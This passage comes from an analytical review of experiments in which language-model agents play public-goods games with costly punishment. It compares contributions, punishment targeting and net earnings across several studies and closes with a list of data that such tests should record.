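| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.18 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −1.31 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

With punishment available, final-round contributions fell at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens per member. A group earns 80 + 0.6·C − 4·P tokens in a round, where C is its total contributions and P is the number of punishment points assigned, so a fall in contributions lowers earnings even if nobody punishes. The largest fall, in the 3-billion-parameter model's groups, reduced the group's earnings by about 5.6 tokens in that round.

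The full loss could be much larger. If each member had assigned just one point, fees and fines would have destroyed another 16 tokens. But Teo doesn't report how many points the agents assigned, or what they contributed with punishment in the earlier rounds, so we can't calculate earnings for the whole game.

Teo contrasts these falls with a rise of about 12 tokens among people. The 16-city experiment didn't find a rise that large in every city, and no Qwen model could have achieved one. The people in Teo's comparison contributed only 3 tokens in the last round without punishment, whereas even the lowest-contributing model contributed 8, which left it no room to add a full 12. The 7-billion-parameter model could have added at most 4.4. A fairer conclusion is that these models had less to gain from punishment than people did, and still gained nothing.

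### Targets and effects in the same groups

The models rank differently under the two criteria. The 32-billion-parameter model comes closest to meeting the target criterion, because it tended to punish low contributors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model looks worst on that criterion, because an agent that contributed 10 tokens more than another could expect about six more punishment points, which would cost it 18 tokens. But both models fail the welfare criterion in the final round.

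Better targeting also did not reliably go with a smaller fall in contributions, so the agents' choice of targets alone was a poor guide to their effect on the group. The 3-billion model had no bias towards punishing high contributors, but its contributions fell the most. The 0.5-billion model had almost no bias either, and its contributions hardly changed.

A slope is also a rough measure of targeting. It shows whether high or low contributors received more points, but not what the punisher had contributed, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the punishment was antisocial.

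These models don't seem to have punished cooperators in revenge, as people often do. The correlation between the punishment points an agent received in one round and those it assigned in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Some of the models already punished the most conspicuous contributor in round one, so Teo suggests that they do it by reflex. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit that explanation, because it punished low contributors more in round one and high contributors more over the whole game.

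The models' play in games without punishment may help explain why punishment didn't raise contributions. Their contributions mostly stayed level or rose slightly from round to round, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that a model picks a way of playing that suits the type of game and sticks to it. If that also holds when agents can punish, a fine is unlikely to change what its target does next.

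### How far to trust the falls

The falls depend on which word the instructions use for the sanction. Teo tried four words at four model sizes, and the figures in the table match those for "deduction". With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens in the last round, slightly more than without punishment. That increase would add 1.1 tokens to the group's earnings, but a single punishment point would more than cancel it. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.70 tokens with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points", a difference twice as large as the fall that the option to punish seemed to cause.

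Teo infers from the wording test that the models contributed less because sanctions are costly, not because of what the sanction was called. But the test never varied the fee or the fine, so it can't show that cost matters.

Another problem is that the program recorded zero points when it couldn't read an agent's free-text answer. If these failures were random, they would shrink the measure of targeting, contrary to Teo's view that they barely affect it. Losing half the answers, for example, would halve the slope. The 3-billion model may therefore look neutral partly because the program missed some of its punishment. Its groups would then also have kept tokens that the agents had tried to destroy, because the game never deducted those fines.

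The results also come from one author's working draft and cover one family of fairly small, older models. The targeting slopes changed considerably with the wording, and Teo asks for a replication before anyone relies on them.

### Agents that reward more than they punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report earnings in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They adapted the experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of one model played fifteen rounds, and punishments and rewards cost the same as they had for people.

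The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. As in the original study, an agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished.

A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so it leaves the group's total unchanged. Earnings per agent should therefore equal 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, minus any losses from punishment. The figures in the losses column are calculated from reported earnings with this formula, assuming that every sanction reached a valid target.

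| Model | Contribution | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment (calculated) | Normalized efficiency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.07 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.83 | 4.4 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.71 | 2.9 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.28 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.71 | 1.9 | 0.31 |
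| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.24 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.49 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.47 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.40 | 7.5 | 0.12 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.39 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.83 | 3.4 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.57 | 70% | 0.88 | 36.95 | 10.6 | −0.25 |

GPT-4o earned the most and almost never punished. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 5 tokens more per round than GPT-4o but earned 1.2 less, because punishment cancelled about two-fifths of what its contributions had added. GPT-4o-mini also contributed more than GPT-4o but lost most of the gain, so its groups would look more successful than they were if judged by contributions alone.

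o3-mini with high reasoning effort contributed 63% of its tokens and still ended up poorer than agents that never contributed or punished. That result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview. The other models had five runs each.

The ordinary models earned an average of 45.5 tokens a round, and the reasoning models 41.1. About four-fifths of this gap comes from the reasoning models' lower contributions and the rest from their larger losses to punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that better reasoning didn't bring more cooperation. That is true of the models they tested between January and March 2025, but newer reasoning models may behave differently.

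People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Since rewards at this price don't destroy any tokens, that preference could save a group a lot of them. But it might also weaken the threat of punishment. Among people, cooperation declined in groups that could only reward.

### Whether fines kept those agents contributing

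Agents in this experiment could always move to the group with sanctions, so there was no condition in which punishment was impossible. We can see how much of the group's earnings punishment destroyed, but not what the agents would have contributed without it.

Extra runs with Llama-3.3-70B suggest that fines had little effect on how much it contributed. Its average contribution was 18.71 tokens originally, 18.80 when the fine fell from 3 tokens to 1, and 18.47 when the fee rose from 1 to 3. If the model contributed mainly to avoid fines, cutting the fine by two-thirds should have made a visible difference. Each change was tested in only one run, but the results are consistent with the model contributing regardless of punishment. In that case, most of the 4.4 tokens a round that its groups lost to punishment did not raise contributions.

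The main results don't show who was punished, so we can't fully apply the target criterion. In the groups of ordinary models, every agent always contributed at least 6 tokens, so no fine hit an agent that had contributed nothing, though some may have hit the lowest contributor in the group.

Agents also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. In the models whose cooperation grew over time, 85% of explanations for punishing or rewarding mentioned encouraging cooperation, and 35% mentioned fairness or ethics. These explanations are weak evidence of whom agents punished, because an agent can say it is encouraging cooperation when it fines a generous member. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stored the contributions and sanctions from every round, so they could tally who was punished without rerunning the experiment.

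### Messages and lessons from earlier games

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) play the common game with punishment. In one version, each agent could send the others a single word before contributing. With this message, contributions rose from 48% of tokens to 71%, but average earnings over the game fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

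This would be a striking case of groups cooperating more and ending up poorer, but the totals may come from games of different lengths. The rules specify ten rounds. In a version with a multiplier of 4, groups with messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens per agent. Without punishment, full contribution would earn each agent 800 tokens in ten rounds and exactly 480 in six. Groups without messages contributed 55% and earned 457.9 tokens per agent, but at that rate they could have earned at most 318 in six rounds.

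If groups with messages played six rounds and the others ten, the result for the ordinary multiplier reverses. Agents would then have earned 21.3 tokens a round with messages and 18.4 without. Unless we know how many rounds each group played, we shouldn't use this comparison to argue that talking makes punishment more wasteful.

Another part of the paper avoids this problem, because every group finished with the same ten-round game. Some agents played only that game. Others played shorter games first, and Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote them a short strategic lesson. Agents with no earlier games earned an average of 211.7 tokens in the ten-round game, compared with 153.6 for those that had completed the full series.

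Madmoun and Lahlou blame the losses on pessimism, because the lessons from short games taught agents to expect betrayal. Pessimism can explain why the agents stopped contributing, but agents who all keep everything and never punish still end with 200 tokens each, so punishment must have destroyed at least 46 tokens per agent. When neutral advice replaced the strategic lessons, average earnings were 251.1. Apparently, instructions can change how much agents lose in a game even when they contain no information about its payoffs.

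One agent's explanation shows how such losses can happen. The agent decided to punish a player who had contributed 10 tokens when the others had given between 12 and 15, and called paying 1 token to take away 3 a "worthwhile investment". The fine is reasonable under the target criterion. But the agent treated the target's loss as a return on its spending, although the group would gain only if contributions rose enough afterwards.

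### When the rules order agents to punish

A developer could also tell agents when to punish. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had a program search for rules that would improve a group's results. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played forty rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the pot multiplied contributions by 1.5. The search produced rules telling agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would, and spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less in the previous round.

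Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and conflict. Groups without rules scored 0.336, and groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.376. The rules also required everyone to contribute, so punishment may not explain the higher score. The paper's appendix defines conflict as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and by that definition a group could score 0.472 only if it spent almost no tokens on punishment. The agents seem to have contributed as required, so there was hardly anyone to fine. Testing whether the threat of punishment helped would take a version with the same requirement but no punishment rule.

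The game also gave agents an unusual reason to punish. The program eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent could protect itself by making someone else poorer. The results are therefore an unreliable guide to groups whose members care only about their own earnings.

Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75 and kept the same rules. Ten contributed tokens now returned 7.5, so six agents that contributed everything lost a total of 15 tokens a round. The groups with the imposed rules went from the best score to the worst. An agent that fined another for keeping its tokens in this game would be enforcing a norm that made everyone poorer. An evaluator who checked only whether fines fell on the lowest contributors would miss this loss.

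Across this game and two others, none of the thirty groups that wrote their own rules proposed the costly peer punishment that the search had found, in which agents pay to punish one another. Some proposed other penalties, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to approve sanctions against its own members. But only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was tested, so the reluctance could equally be specific to that model.

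### Current frontier models

A limited search found no 2026 experiment that let leading models pay to fine one another and reported net earnings. Two related studies leave out the fee and fine. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report violations and the system can remove offenders. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which includes Claude Opus 5.5, studies how agents divide resources between their own group and another. It found that publicly reprimanding a member who had defected was more effective than restitution. A reprimand needn't destroy any earnings, so it would be useful to compare with fines.

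The results for older models may not apply to these newer ones. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which rates of cooperation varied 48-fold across 25 models. Those models also stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, but the Qwen models did not. A model that plans for the last round might respond to a threat of punishment differently from a small Qwen model, or might factor in that the threat is about to expire.

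### What a test must record

None of these experiments supplies everything needed to judge punishment under both criteria.

| | Teo | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Madmoun and Lahlou | Niranjani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game without punishment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Targets of punishment | Slope only | Not in main results | Examples only | Not in main results |
| Earnings after fees and fines | No | Yes | Yes, but number of rounds unclear | Part of a combined score |

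A test that could apply both would need to record:

- results from the same game without the punishment stage, using the same model, instructions, number of rounds and information about contributions
- what each agent contributed in every round, and what the others saw if the record could be wrong
- who assigned each punishment point and who received it
- the fee and fine actually charged for each point, with rewards listed separately
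- every agent's earnings after each round, how many rounds the group played, and whether the agents knew when the game would end
- unreadable answers, kept separate from decisions not to punish
- the exact model version and full instructions, including the name given to the sanction

To apply the welfare criterion, an evaluator needs the game without punishment and the earnings after each round. The evaluator can then compare total earnings over any number of rounds up to the full game. To apply the target criterion, the evaluator needs the contributions and a record of who assigned each punishment point to whom, so that the target's contribution can be compared with the punisher's and with the group average.

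A test should also repeat the game with several wordings, because one word changed contributions by almost 5 tokens in Teo's 14-billion-parameter model. If the instructions tell agents to contribute, the test needs another version that keeps that instruction but removes punishment.

Recording all this takes little space. A four-player game has twelve possible pairings of punisher and target, so ten rounds take 120 lines, each listing the two players' contributions, the points assigned and the tokens destroyed.
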